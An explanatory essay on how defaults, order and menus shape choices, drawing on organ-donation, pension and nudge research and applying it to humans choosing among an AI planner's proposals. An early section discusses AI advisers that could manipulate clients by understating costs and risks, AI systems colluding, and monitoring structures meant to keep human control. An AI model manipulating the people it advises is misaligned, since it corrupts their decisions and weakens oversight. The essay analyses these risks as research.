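# How defaults, order and menus shape choices, and what this implies for people choosing among an AI's recommendations

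## The question: who decides when an AI proposes the plans

An AI planner is an AI system that generates candidate plans for a human to choose from. It comes up in discussions of how people could use very capable AI without giving up control to it, because a person makes the final choice. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a technical report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, K. Eric Drexler argued that people can benefit from AI systems' competence without handing them strategic decisions, since a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options for a human to choose from. He granted that the need for speed would push people to let machines act on their own in missile defence or high-frequency trading. But he expected senior decision makers to keep strategic choices for themselves, because strategic plans run for years, the stakes are higher and the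 criteria are often ambiguous.

Drexler's January 2026 restatement, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, describes the division of labour, which he takes from how institutions already run large projects. Competing generative models propose plans and criticise each other's. Humans choose among the plans, with advice from AI systems that identify problems and clarify trade-offs. Specialised systems then carry out bounded parts of the chosen plan, each with a defined authority and budget, and assessments of the results inform the next round of planning. Drexler answers the objection that the AI systems might collude by arguing that proposers, critics and monitors have opposed roles, so people can trust the structure as a whole without needing any single component to be reliable.

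Drexler also argues that the way developers reward an AI adviser affects whether it has an incentive to manipulate clients. Suppose a client will follow a plan with probability p, and V is the expected value of the outcome if they do. Developers who reward the adviser for results are in effect rewarding it for p × V, which it can increase by understating the plan's costs and risks to raise p. If they reward it for V alone, it gains nothing by pushing the client to accept. Such a system could offer plans with different mixtures of cost, benefit and risk, where any plan that is worse than another in one respect is better in some other. But Drexler warned that if developers compete for customers, the systems that spread may be the ones whose advice is most appealing, whatever its value.

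A menu can influence people even if nobody means it to. The competing proposers' plans have to appear on one screen in some order, with some figures in view and others a click away, and perhaps with one plan already ticked. If people mostly take the first plan or the ticked one, the layout largely determines their choice, even though they are formally free to choose and nobody has removed an option or lied. Drexler allows that a decision maker short of time could "scan a menu of presumably excellent options and make a quick, gut choice". Layout would probably matter a good deal in such a choice.

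Psychologists and economists have spent decades measuring how much it counts, nearly always in smaller decisions than the ones Drexler has in mind.

### The vocabulary

Choice architecture is the way a designer presents options: what is preselected, what order the options come in, how many there are and how they are described. A parent who asks a child "pyjamas first or teeth first?" is using it. *Choice Architecture* (Thaler, Sunstein and Balz, 2012) calls the person who creates the environment of a decision a choice architect, and points out that people notice only some of the features that influence them. *Beyond nudges* (Johnson, Shu and colleagues, 2012), a catalogue of the architect's tools, argues that no presentation is neutral because every one has a default, even if it is only that nothing changes when the chooser does nothing. On that view, an AI planner cannot avoid influencing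 the choice, though its influence may range from large to almost none.

A nudge is a change in presentation meant to shift choices without removing options or materially changing incentives. One example is an electricity bill that shows the neighbours' average consumption beside the household's own. *Nudges and Nudging* (Sunstein, 2025) emphasises liberty, since a nudge steers people but lets them go their own way. The definition used here includes intention, which matters for AI planners because the order of a list can shift choices when nobody meant it to. Such a shift would be a presentation effect but not a nudge.

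The default is the option that takes effect if the chooser does nothing, such as a newsletter subscription whose box is already ticked on an order form. A recommendation is an option marked as advised. A waiter who suggests the fish is recommending it, but the fish is not the default, because a guest who says nothing does not get it. An option can be both a default and a recommendation. A chooser may also infer a recommendation from a default, assuming that whoever designed the form thinks the ticked option is the right one. This inference is called implied endorsement.

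In an active choice, there is no default and the person must pick an option to continue. Many online shops, for example, will not take payment until the customer has selected a delivery method. *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (Carroll, Choi and colleagues, 2009) studies this design in pension enrolment and describes it as "no default and compulsory choice".

### What an AI planner controls

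An AI planner can influence which options exist, how the chooser sees them, and what arguments are made for them. Each kind of influence needs a different safeguard. If no system generates a certain plan, the human cannot choose it and will probably never notice its absence. The best protection is to have several planners compete, as Drexler proposes. He also proposes critics, who can challenge misleading arguments for a plan. Presentation can still influence the choice when both safeguards have worked, so that all the good plans are on the menu and every statement about them is true. Drexler's 2026 outline includes proposers, critics and monitors, but no one responsible for how the options are laid out.

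Most of what follows is about presentation, which can't always be separated from the choice of which options to offer. Johnson and colleagues distinguish tools that structure the task from tools that describe the options, and they count both defaults and the number of options as structural. They also report that product recommendation systems can steer buyers through the other products displayed beside the recommended one, so adding one option can change how another is presented. Shortening a menu also affects both presentation and content, since a shorter list is easier to read but has fewer plans on it.

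### The measure

The presentation effect is the difference, in percentage points, in how often people choose an option when the same menu is presented in two ways. For example, an experimenter randomly assigns 200 people to two groups of 100 and shows both groups a menu with two plans, A and B. In the group that sees A preselected, 70 people choose A, and in the group that sees B preselected, 40 do. The presentation effect is 30 points.

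A percentage point is the unit for the difference between two percentages, so going from 40 to 70 percent is a rise of 30 points, or 75 percent of the starting value. Many studies instead report a standardized effect size, usually Cohen's d, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread) of individual scores. A 30-point difference in the middle of the scale is a d of roughly 0.6 or 0.7. A 95 percent confidence interval is a range computed by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the study. With 100 people in each group, the interval around the 30-point rise would run from about 17 to 43 points.

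The 30 points are a lower bound on how many choices turned on the preselection. Some people may be contrary. They distrust the ticked box and take the other plan because of it, and in the totals each of them cancels somebody who went along with the tick. Two quite different populations produce the same result:

| Kind of chooser | Nobody is contrary | 10 in 100 are contrary |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses A either way | 40 | 30 |
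| Chooses B either way | 30 | 20 |
| Takes whichever plan is preselected | 30 | 40 |
| Takes whichever plan is not preselected | 0 | 10 |

In both columns, 70 people choose A when A has the tick and 40 choose it when B does. In the left column the preselection moved 30 people, so the presentation effect is exact. In the right column it moved 50. The figures are also consistent with 30 contrary choosers, in which case the preselection moved 90 people out of 100 and only ten had a settled choice, all for A. How common contrary choosers are depends on the setting, and someone who suspects the planner of having an interest in the outcome seems more likely to be one than a new employee filling in a pension form.

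### What the choices reveal about preferences

Economists ordinarily infer what people want from what they choose. This inference fails when a person's choice changes with which option is preselected, since she cannot prefer A to B and B to A at once. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, preserve part of it by treating a choice as evidence of a preference only if the person would choose the same way whichever option was preselected. Someone who chooses A when B is preselected presumably wants A. If A is preselected, she may want A or may just accept whatever is preselected, and we can't tell which from that one choice.

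The method does not require anyone to choose twice. If nobody is contrary, everyone who goes against the tick belongs to the consistent group, and random assignment makes them a fair sample of it. In the example, 40 percent choose A against a tick for B, and 30 percent choose B against a tick for A. So 70 percent of people are consistent, and among them the share that prefers A is 40 / (40 + 30), or 57 percent. For the whole population, Goldin and Reck can conclude only that between 40 and 70 percent prefer A, because the choices of the movable 30 percent don't reveal what they want. If some people may be contrary, the range widens to between 10 and 100 percent, which is nearly useless. Most people could then prefer an option that most people reject under both presentations.

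Two of the assumptions deserve attention when an AI draws up the menu. One is that the tick carries no information about which option is better. Goldin and Reck defend this for pensions, partly because employees outside the automatic scheme at the firm they studied did not move their contributions to the default rate, as they might have done if they took it for advice. The assumption looks much weaker for an AI planner. People consult one because its plans may be better informed than their own, so preselection is some evidence in a plan's favour. Following the tick may then be sensible, and the 30 points would include some reasoned deference as well as inertia, though they would still measure how far the choice followed the presentation.

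The other assumption is that people do not make the same mistake under both presentations. Goldin and Reck give the case of people who overvalue immediate rewards whichever option is the default. These people choose consistently, but not what they would want on reflection. The equivalent for an AI planner would be a cost estimate that is wrong on every version of the screen, so that changing which option is pre-ticked would never expose the error.

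A large presentation effect does not prove that anyone was harmed. Goldin and Reck studied a large American firm where 49 percent of new employees joined the pension plan when they had to sign up and 86 percent when they had to opt out. They calculate that 63 percent of employees would have made the same choice under either rule, and that 78 percent of those preferred to be in the plan. The other 37 percent went with the default, so Goldin and Reck can only estimate what they wanted. If employees of the same pay, age, sex and race want the same things whether or not defaults move them, an estimated 71 percent of this group preferred to join. If instead, among such similar employees, the people who stay with the default are those with little to gain by leaving it, the estimate is 56 percent. Both estimates depend heavily on their assumptions, but under either one, automatic enrolment gave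 most of the people it moved the option they would have preferred.

A default can also lead people to act against their wishes. In an invented example by the same authors, an internet company asks customers for permission to use their data. When conditions for deciding are poor, 40 percent give permission if they have to opt in and 65 percent if they have to opt out. When conditions improve, for example because customers have more time, the figures are 45 and 50 percent. Better conditions free 20 customers in every 100 from the default's influence, and only five of them want to share their data. In poor conditions, the other 15 share it against their wishes if they have to opt out. The default effect in those conditions is 25 percentage points, which is smaller than at the pension firm but does more damage.

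Removing the default is not always the remedy. In a model of pension enrolment by Carroll and colleagues, requiring employees to choose works best when they are strongly inclined to procrastinate and differ widely in what they need. Financial illiteracy, however, favours automatic enrolment. A person who must choose among plans that an AI understands far better than he does is in a similar position to the financially illiterate employee. A good default may well serve him better than a compulsory choice, but if he always accepts it, whoever sets the default is choosing for him.

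## How far a preselected option moves choices

In the best-known experiment on defaults, from 2003, 161 participants imagined that they had just moved to a new American state and had to decide whether to be organ donors. One group read that new residents were not donors unless they changed their status, and another read that they were donors unless they changed it. Changing it took one mouse click. A third group had no default and had to choose. When the default was not to donate, 42 percent agreed to be donors, compared with 82 percent when the default was to donate and 79 percent when there was no default.

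The presentation effect between the two defaults is 40 points, so at least 40 answers in 100 depended on which status was preset. But the sample was small, and if the three groups were about equal in size, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 23 to 57 points.

The active-choice group helps show which default changed people's answers. Compared with active choice, a consent default raised agreement by 3 points, which could easily be chance, while a refusal default lowered it by 37. Assuming nobody would reject whichever option was preset, 42 people in 100 would donate under either default, 18 would refuse under either, and 40 would accept the default. About 37 of those 40 agreed to donate when they had to choose for themselves, though the choice was hypothetical. If only 45 percent had agreed under active choice, the gap between the two defaults would still have been 40 points,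 but most of it would have come from the consent default leading people to agree when they would otherwise have refused.

Chandrashekar, Adelina and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 1,920 Americans in *Defaults versus framing*, after publishing their hypotheses and analysis plan. The organ-donor default again influenced choices, and its effect was just as strong when participants read that their consent would lapse after three years. People were apparently not keeping the default only because the choice seemed permanent.

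The same participants then faced a second preselected answer, modelled on a 2002 study, about whether they wanted to hear about future health surveys. The default made no detectable difference, but the wording did. More people ended up on the list when the option read "Notify me" than when it read "Do NOT notify me". A further test offered half the participants information about organ donation, and again the default had no detectable effect. The default may have mattered only for the donor question because that question was imaginary, whereas the other two came with a promise of real messages in the participant's inbox. But the questions also differed in subject, so we can't tell from this experiment whether that was the reason.

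### From consent to transplants

Under an opt-in organ donation law, only people who register are donors, while an opt-out law counts every adult as a willing donor unless they have objected. *Opt-out defaults do not increase organ donation rates* (Dallacker, Appelius and colleagues, 2024) starts from a 2003 comparison of eleven European countries, which found average consent of about 15 percent in the four opt-in countries and 98 percent in the seven opt-out countries. The highest opt-in figure was 27.5 percent, in the Netherlands, where the government had sent more than 12 million letters asking people to register, in a population of 15.8 million. The lowest opt-out figure was 85.9 percent, in Sweden.

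The gap is much wider than the one in the experiment, no doubt partly because changing one's status took a form or a phone call rather than a click. But the two percentages count different things. People in an opt-in country count as consenting only if they signed up, while people in an opt-out country count unless they have an objection on file, even if they have never thought about the matter.

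Consent was more than six times as high under opt-out laws as under opt-in laws, but the number of actual donors differed far less. After adjusting for transplant infrastructure, education and religion, the 2003 comparison estimated 16.4 deceased donors per million people under opt-out laws and 14.1 under opt-in laws, a difference of about 16 percent.

Even that difference may not come from the law, since countries with opt-out laws differ from the others in many ways. *Qualitative Content and Discourse Analysis Comparing the Current Consent Systems* notes that Spain and England now have similar consent laws. Spain had 46.7 donors per million in 2022, and England's rate has never been close to that. In *Does changing defaults save lives?*, Steffel, Williams and Tannenbaum (2020) reviewed experiments, comparisons between countries and comparisons over time. They concluded that rates of consent,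 donation and transplantation are all higher under opt-out laws, but that the law is one factor among many.

Dallacker and colleagues objected that the earlier comparisons over time had not accounted for the general rise in donation as transplant services improve. They followed Argentina, Chile, Sweden, Uruguay and Wales from before each country's switch to opt-out until 2022. The odds of donation rose by about 2.7 percent a year regardless of the law. The switch was associated with a 1.7 percent fall in the odds, with a 95 percent credible interval from a 6.6 percent fall to a 3.5 percent rise (given the model and the data, the true value has a 95 percent probability of lying in this range). That rules out an average gain of anything like 16 percent in these five countries. The result is weaker evidence about other opt-out countries. Dallacker and colleagues began with 39 and had to drop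 34, mostly because reliable records began too late to show donation rates before the law.

Güntürkün, Studte and colleagues (2025), in *Crowding-out effects of opt-out defaults*, compared the change in deceased donor rates in six countries that switched to opt-out laws between 2005 and 2021 with the change over the same years in 18 countries that kept opt-in laws. On average, the switch added 1.21 donors per million a year, or 7 percent, with an interval from a loss of 0.70 to a gain of 3.12, so it may have had a modest benefit or none. Results also varied widely between countries. Argentina and Wales each gained about five donors per million, while England lost more than three.

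The number of living donors, who give a kidney or part of a liver while alive, fell by 4.59 per million, or 29 percent. Güntürkün and colleagues argue that people under an opt-out law believe the organ shortage is over. In their survey of 435 Germans and Austrians, the Austrians, who have an opt-out law, were less willing to give an organ to a friend, a distant relative or a stranger, but just as willing to give one to a close family member such as a child or spouse. If this explanation is right, a default can change a decision it does not cover. The evidence is only suggestive, because just England, Scotland and the Netherlands had statistically clear falls individually, and all three changed their laws during the COVID-19 pandemic.

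The timing is clearer in Wales, which switched to opt-out organ donation in December 2015. *Process evaluation of specialist nurse implementation* reports that 125 of 205 potential donor cases, or 61 percent, ended in consent in the first 18 months, well above the 45.8 percent of 2014/15. Some of that increase would probably have happened anyway, because 2014/15 was an unusually poor year and consent in the rest of the United Kingdom rose from 58.6 to 63.1 percent over a similar period without a change of law.

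England's opt-out law for organ donation took effect in May 2020. O'Neill, Thomas and colleagues (2024), in *Trends in organ donation in England, Scotland and Wales*, note that the pandemic made the early results hard to judge. Jansen, Wind and colleagues (2026), in *Five years after introduction of an opt-out consent system for organ donation*, report that the consent rate among families approached by English hospitals fell from 69 percent in 2020 to 57 percent in 2025. The number of deceased donors fell from 1,432 in 2019 to 1,207 in 2025. An official evaluation concluded that the law was unlikely to have caused the decline in consent, and Jansen and colleagues point to the public's falling regard for the health service. Any increase in consent due to the default was too small to offset the other causes.

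Much of the explanation is that doctors still ask the family. In January 2026, 40 percent of people in England had registered a yes to organ donation and 4 percent a no, so the law infers consent from silence for more than half. In those cases, fewer than half of families agree to donation. The default changed the legal meaning of not registering, but it gave relatives no evidence of what the dead person wanted.

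The Netherlands went further, writing to every adult and recording anyone who did not reply as having "no objection". Families refuse in more than half of these cases too. The share of potential donors with a registered refusal rose from 16 percent in 2017 to 39 percent in 2025, presumably because many people who had never registered anything now had a reason to say no. Consent among the families whom doctors approached rose from 48 percent in 2020 to 56 percent in 2025, but doctors no longer approach most families of people who registered a refusal, so the families they do ask are a more willing group. Across all potential donors, consent stayed at about 35 percent throughout. The number of donors rose modestly, to a record 360 in 2024.

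### Joining a pension plan

Pensions show more clearly what one person does over time, because no relative intervenes at the end. The 401(k), the standard American workplace pension, invests part of each employee's pre-tax pay for retirement, and the employer often adds a matching contribution. In *The Power of Suggestion*, Madrian and Shea (2000) studied a large health-care and insurance company that changed its enrolment rule on 1 April 1998. Before then, new staff had to wait a year and then fill in a form or make a phone call to join. From that date, everyone could join immediately, and the company enrolled new hires automatically unless they declined.

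The useful comparison is between employees hired in the year before the change, who had to sign up, and those hired in the year after, who had to opt out. The earlier group could join from April 1998 and the later group from their first day, and neither received a match until they had worked there for a year. Goldin and Reck analysed this firm, where participation was 49 percent in the earlier group and 86 percent in the later one, a presentation effect of 37 points. Madrian and Shea mostly compared the groups on a single date, when the earlier group had been at the company about a year longer. Since participation tends to rise with length of service, the gap at equal service was probably wider.

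The default also affected how much people saved and where the money went. The company enrolled automatic members at 3 percent of pay and put all of it in a money-market fund, which holds short-term debt and carries little risk. A substantial fraction of them kept both settings, although very few earlier employees had chosen that combination. After an employee's first year, the company added 50 cents to each dollar the employee contributed, up to 6 percent of pay, so someone who stayed at 3 percent received only half of the full match.

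The same default therefore brought in employees who would have saved nothing and held at 3 percent some who would otherwise have chosen more. Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2001) found in *For Better or for Worse* that half of automatically enrolled participants were still at the default rate and in the default fund after three years. In their sample the two effects roughly cancelled out, so average accumulated savings barely changed. Savings rose at the bottom of the distribution, where far fewer people ended up outside the plan. Measuring only enrollment would have missed that the default also lowered some employees' contributions.

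Participation also catches up to some extent when people have to sign up. A graph in NBER's *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools* shows participation among workers hired before automatic enrolment began at a 3 percent contribution rate. About a quarter had joined after one month, 55 percent after two and 80 percent by month 20. Many of the people who look like non-savers in early data therefore joined later.

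### How much of the saving lasts

In *Smaller than We Thought?* (2024), Choi, Laibson and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the 2001 study, followed nine firms that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic escalation (contribution rates rise at set dates unless the employee opts out) or both between 2005 and 2011. They compared 62,430 employees hired in the year after each change with 55,937 hired in the year before. Their measure, stricter than the 2001 study's, was the constant saving rate that would have given each person the retirement money they actually had on leaving the firm.

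The estimated effect on saving depends heavily on what the calculation includes. The policies appear to raise saving by 2.6 percent of income on average if one extrapolates from first-year contributions and assumes that 85 percent of people accept escalation. Choi and colleagues replaced these assumptions with employees' actual behavior over five years, then subtracted cash withdrawals and the matching contributions that people forfeited by leaving early. The estimated gain fell to 0.6 percent of income.

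The effect shrinks partly because workers in the comparison group raised their contributions faster than those who were automatically enrolled. Choi and colleagues cite an estimate from 46 plans that suggests the comparison group catches up even earlier. Among workers who stay at a firm, automatic enrolment stops adding to total contributions after the first year. If that estimate is right, the default mainly led workers to save earlier rather than to save more.

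Job changes accounted for much of the remaining reduction in the default's effect on savings. In plans with an automatic feature run by the investment company Vanguard, 29 percent of new employees had left within a year and 52 percent within three. At the firms Choi and colleagues studied, departing employees took 42 percent of balances in cash. The average share withdrawn was 9 percentage points higher among automatically enrolled employees because they were more likely to leave with small balances, which people tend to cash out. The people a default most easily brings into saving may also be the least committed to keeping their savings.

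Automatic escalation of contributions was the weakest of these defaults. An influential earlier study had reported that about 85 percent of employees accept it, but its data ended before the first increase took effect in nearly all of the plans. In 21 plans where Choi and colleagues could observe the increases, 43 percent of employees accepted the first, 36 percent the second and 29 percent the third. Vanguard's figures are higher, at around 60 percent for each of the first three years. When Choi and colleagues assumed Vanguard's level of acceptance, the estimated gain at the firms with escalation rose by only 0.4 percent of income.

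These results come from a small sample of nine firms, and the calculation assumes that people who leave their employer will behave the same way at the next one and find the same kind of plan there. Defaults also don't always weaken as they become more demanding. Britain raised the minimum default pension contribution from 2 to 5 and then to 8 percent of income without a significant increase in opting out. But over the same period, the employer contribution that employees would lose by opting out rose from 1 to 3 percent of income, so they also had a growing financial incentive to stay enrolled.

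### The average across experiments

A meta-analysis that combined the results of 58 studies of defaults, with 73,675 participants, found an average effect of d = 0.68 (95 percent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). In a two-option choice that would otherwise split people about evenly, that is a presentation effect of roughly 27 to 30 percentage points. The effects in the organ-donation experiment and the pension study were somewhat larger.

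The interval shows how precisely the 58 studies estimate the average effect. A new default's effect could fall well outside it, because results varied much more widely from study to study. Most studies found a positive effect, several found no effect distinguishable from chance, and in two the default backfired. Defaults worked better in consumer choices than in environmental ones, and better when people took the preselected option as advice or as something they already had. These factors explain part of the variation, but much of it remains unexplained.

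The average may also be too high because of publication bias. Researchers and journals are more likely to publish an experiment that worked than one that didn't, so a search of the literature turns up too many successes. Researchers have argued since 2022 about this bias in studies of all kinds of nudges.

### The dispute over nudges

Mertens and colleagues started the argument in 2022 with a meta-analysis of 447 effects from 212 publications, covering changes to information, reminders and the structure of choices. They estimated an average effect of d = 0.43. They found signs of publication bias but mostly did not account for it in their main conclusions.

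Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalyzed the same data with a method that averages over many possible models of publication bias. The models use two signs of this bias: a shortage of results that miss statistical significance, and a tendency for small, imprecise studies to report larger effects than big ones. The corrected average effect was 0.04, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.14.

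The title claims less than many readers took from it. Maier and colleagues report Bayes factors, which compare how probable the data are if there is an average effect with how probable they are if there is none. For all nudges together the ratio was close to one, so the data were about equally probable either way. For nudges that only supply information, the data were about 34 times more probable if the average effect was zero. Defaults belong to a third category, changes to the structure of a choice, for which the evidence was inconclusive. The corrected estimate for that category was 0.12, but the interval ran up to 0.43. When Maier and colleagues kept only the most precise result from each study, the estimate rose to 0.23 and the Bayes factor to about three to one in favour of an effect.

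Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, applied three other corrections to the same data and got averages of −0.01, 0.07 and 0.08, but they were more interested in how widely the effects varied. Even assuming severe publication bias, 95 percent of the effects would lie within one unit of d on either side of the average, so some nudges could have large effects and others could do harm. Until someone can predict which nudges will do which, they see no reason to expect large and consistent effects, with a few exceptions, of which they name one, defaults.

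They support it by citing the 58-study meta-analysis. That support is weaker than it looks, because failed studies could in principle be missing from an average of default studies too. Evidence that doesn't depend on an average of published experiments makes a better case for defaults. Chandrashekar and colleagues committed to their analysis in advance, used a large sample, and reported the failures along with the success. Madrian and Shea had company records of what employees did with their own pay.

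Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?*, a reanalysis from September 2026, rejects the idea of a single average effect. If apples improved health and oranges damaged it by the same amount, the average effect of fruit would be zero, even though apples were beneficial. The studies that Mertens and colleagues pooled are at least as varied. The largest effect, d = 3.08, comes from a cafeteria that served bigger portions on some days than on others. Many customers finished their plates, so they got identical scores for how much of the main dish they had eaten. This reduced the spread of scores, and because d is calculated by dividing by that spread, it inflated the result. Measured by calories in the whole meal, the effect was about 0.80. It is also debatable whether serving a larger portion is a nudge.

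The reanalysis also shows that the corrections in both commentaries depend on assuming that true effects follow a symmetric bell curve. If that curve had a mean of 0.04 and a standard deviation of about 0.3 (the spread that Replication Index obtained using the method of Maier and colleagues), about 45 percent of nudges would push people the wrong way. Yet 91 percent of the reported effects are positive, so the models fit only if many results in which nudges backfired went unpublished. Such results may exist, but it is also possible that most nudges do very little, a few do a lot, and hardly any backfire. In that case, the curve is lopsided and the true average is above zero. We can't tell from the published results which explanation is right.

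Replication Index then averages only the positive half of each fitted curve, and gets 0.26 from one model and 0.44 from the other. These averages add little, because the positive half of any bell curve centred near zero has a positive mean, and its size depends almost entirely on the curve's width. Someone about to try a new nudge also doesn't know which half it will fall in. Another estimate does not use a bell curve and includes only the positive published results. It puts their average true effect at 0.37, with an interval from 0.14 to 0.60, but it also leaves out the failures.

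Trials whose results are reported even when the nudge fails avoid the problem. *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications* recommends relying on such trials alongside statistical corrections, because a correction that assumes the wrong amount of bias gives the wrong answer. Government nudge units, which test small changes to letters, forms and websites, come closer to reporting every result than academic journals do. Chandrashekar and colleagues cite a comparison by DellaVigna and Linos (2022), who found larger effects in published academic trials than in trials reported by American nudge units. This difference fits the suspicion that selective publication has inflated the academic averages, but it concerns nudges in general and does not show how much to reduce the figure for defaults.

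### From a first choice to an outcome

A reasonable first guess for the effect of a default on an untested menu is 27 to 30 points. It would be a poor forecast for any particular menu, because the same people followed one preselected answer and ignored another within a few minutes. To learn how far preselection moves the users of an AI planner, a developer would have to vary the preselected plan at random and count how often users choose each plan when it is preselected and when it is not.

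What happens after the choice determines how much of that shift reaches the final outcome. Families could refuse a donation that the law presumed, and employees could join late, change their contribution rate or cash out. A human who picks a preselected plan might also have chances to correct the choice. Drexler's outline includes some, since assessments of results inform the next round of planning. These chances help most when a plan unfolds slowly and the alternatives stay open. If the plan commits the money or closes off the alternatives in its first week, the chooser can't change course later, as an employee could by enrolling in month 20.

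## Why people keep the preselected option

Two defaults can change choices by the same amount for different reasons. People may keep a preselected option because switching takes effort, because they don't notice that they have a choice, because they take the preselection as advice, or because they compare the alternatives with it and dislike what they would lose by switching. Most defaults probably combine several of these causes, so people may still keep the default after a designer removes one of them. The most informative studies rule out some of the causes and measure the effect that remains.

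### The cost of leaving

In the simplest model, a person weighs what she would gain by leaving the default against what leaving would cost her. Let v_d be the value of the default to her, v* the value of the best option on the menu, and c the cost of leaving, all in dollars. She leaves if

v* − v_d > c.

The cost c covers the form or phone call and the work of learning about the alternatives, comparing them and deciding. She has to do most of this work before she knows v*, so her decision depends on the gain she expects. Someone who assumes the alternatives are much the same will keep the default without looking at them.

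Suppose the preselected insurance plan is worth $300 a year to a customer and the best alternative is worth $340. She would pay $25 to avoid spending an evening comparing plans and another $5 to avoid filling out the form to switch. The $40 gain exceeds the $30 cost, so she switches and ends up $10 better off. If the best alternative were worth only $320, she would rightly keep the preselected plan, because switching would gain her only $20. Replacing the form with a single click would reduce the cost only to $25, because she would still have to compare the plans.

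People often put off a task like this because the effort comes today and the benefit later, and they give extra weight to the present. Economists call this "present bias". Brot-Goldberg, Layton and colleagues (2021), in *The Behavioral Foundations of Default Effects*, include it in the model by multiplying the gain by a number β between 0 and 1. If β is 0.5, the $40 gain feels like $20, which is less than the $30 cost, so she keeps a plan she would be better off leaving. She would switch only if the gain were more than $60.

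A worse default can then leave her better off. If the preselected plan were worth $270, switching would gain her $70, which would feel like $35. She would pay the $30 cost to switch and end up with $310, compared with the $300 she gets by staying in the better default. Choi, Laibson and colleagues developed a theory of this kind for retirement saving in *Passive Decisions and Potent Defaults*. In their theory, the best default is sometimes an extreme one because it makes procrastinators opt out sooner. They also note that the cost of opting out changes over time, so it can make sense to wait for a convenient moment.

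Whether such a default is a good idea depends on why people keep it. Goldin and Reck (2020), in *Optimal Defaults with Normative Ambiguity*, studied a designer who can't tell whether people keep the default by mistake or because of a preference that deserves respect. They found that the designer can't work out the best policy without settling this. Depending on the answer, the designer should either choose a default that few people will leave or push people to choose for themselves.

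### Money against a default in Afghanistan

Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani (2018), in *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?*, compared the effects of a default and financial incentives in a trial with 949 employees of Roshan, Afghanistan's largest mobile phone operator. Each employee received a savings account linked to their salary. By default, the company paid 5 percent of salary into the account for a randomly chosen half of the employees and nothing for the other half, but everyone could change their rate to anything from 0 to 10 percent. The company also randomly assigned each employee a match of 0, 25 or 50 percent of what they saved, paid after six months if they had withdrawn nothing.

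After two paydays, these percentages of employees were contributing:

| Employer's match | Preset rate 0 percent | Preset rate 5 percent | Presentation effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 48 | 47 points |
| 25 percent | 27 | 71 | 44 points |
| 50 percent | 57 | 86 | 29 points |

Averaged over the three levels of matching, the default raised participation by 40 percentage points, which Blumenstock and colleagues describe as roughly the effect of a 50 percent match. As the model predicts, more people left the zero default when the match was higher. But more than 40 percent of employees with a zero default and a 50 percent match were still not saving.

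The default had less influence on how much people saved. With a 50 percent match, the default made no detectable difference to the average contribution rate, because most people who signed up chose the maximum of 10 percent, while many of those preset at 5 percent stayed there. The results for pension enrolment were similarly mixed.

The design also ruled out several explanations. The company assigned the preset rates by an open lottery, so employees had no reason to read them as advice, and only 6 of 472 actively chose the 5 percent rate. Switching took little physical effort, since employees could call, email or text the personnel department. Blumenstock and colleagues then tried to get people to switch with text-message reminders and surveys about their finances. Neither had a significant effect, which suggests that most employees had not simply forgotten about the account.

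A financial consultation did get people to switch. The part most closely associated with switching was a calculation of how much money the employee would accumulate at different contribution rates. This suggests that the effort of comparing options, as distinct from filling in the form, is a large part of c. Employees who showed present bias in separate tests were also more likely to keep their default. *Who is a passive saver under opt-in and auto-enrollment* reports something similar for retirement plans. Present bias was the strongest behavioural predictor of contributions under automatic enrolment, whereas financial literacy played an important role when people had to sign up.

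One result does not fit a model in which people have fixed preferences and only the effort of acting on them varies. After the six months, the company ended the matching and asked every employee to actively choose whether to keep saving. Overall, 45 percent said yes, and the figure was 10 points higher among those whose rate had originally been preset at 5 percent. Nobody had a default any more, so the difference must come from something the earlier default had changed, such as what employees had learned about how much they could comfortably save.

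### People who never look

The Afghan employees had all attended an hour's training on the account, so they knew they had a choice. Many people who face a default learn about it only from a letter. Brot-Goldberg and colleagues studied one such group, the low-income members of Medicare Part D, the drug insurance programme for older Americans. When people on Medicaid, the public insurance for the poor, turn 65, Medicare randomly assigns each of them a free private drug plan and sends a letter naming it. They can choose another plan before the assigned one starts or in any later month.

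These members pay almost the same to use any of the plans, which differ mainly in the drugs they cover. In New York in 2009, for example, six of the nine free plans covered the cholesterol drug Lipitor. A member whose plan doesn't cover her drug must pay the full price, take a substitute or change plans. An official website will suggest the best plan for anyone who enters a list of their drugs.

Only 16 percent of new members chose a plan for themselves before coverage began, and the other 84 percent went into the one Medicare had picked. Five years later, 55 percent had still never made an active choice. They probably didn't stay because the plan suited them, since Medicare had assigned it without considering their needs. For members in New York and Texas, Brot-Goldberg and colleagues also knew which drugs each person had been taking at 64. Even among those assigned to the free plan that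 covered the fewest of their drugs, under 10 percent left before it started and under 45 percent left within five years. People with badly matched plans were not consistently more likely to leave than those with well-matched ones.

People may also stay in a plan for years because switching is a nuisance. A new plan may require fresh authorisation for some prescriptions and substitutes for others. To test this explanation, Brot-Goldberg and colleagues used a rule that sometimes makes switching the default. Each year, insurers submit their prices, and Medicare then sets its subsidy at an average of them. If a plan costs more than the subsidy, Medicare moves the members it had assigned there to a free plan, usually one picked at random, unless they object. Insurers can't know the subsidy in advance, so whether a plan's price lands just above or just below it is largely luck. Members of the plans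 just above and just below the subsidy were similar in age, sex, illness and past spending.

Fewer than 1 percent of members just below the line, where the default was to stay, changed plans, compared with about 97 percent of those just above it, where the default was to move. Hardly any of those above the line objected to being moved, and only 0.5 percent went back to their old plan during the following year. Many would have objected if members had been staying put to avoid the trouble of a new plan.

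Price accounts for some of this, because members who chose to stay in a plan above the line had to pay the difference, which could be as little as two or three dollars a month. Brot-Goldberg and colleagues estimated the effect of price by looking at members who had chosen their own plan. Medicare does not move these people, so their default was to stay whether their plan was above or below the line. Their rate of leaving rose by about 20 percentage points when the plan stopped being free. Price sensitivity could therefore explain up to a quarter of the jump among the assigned members.

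Members whom Medicare moved to a default plan spent 6.4 percent less on drugs on average. Spending fell by 12.6 percent among those moved to a poorly matched plan and 4.3 percent among those moved to a better one. Spending on drugs for chronic conditions also fell. Yet the proportion who made an active choice differed by only 2.3 percentage points between the best-matched and worst-matched plans.

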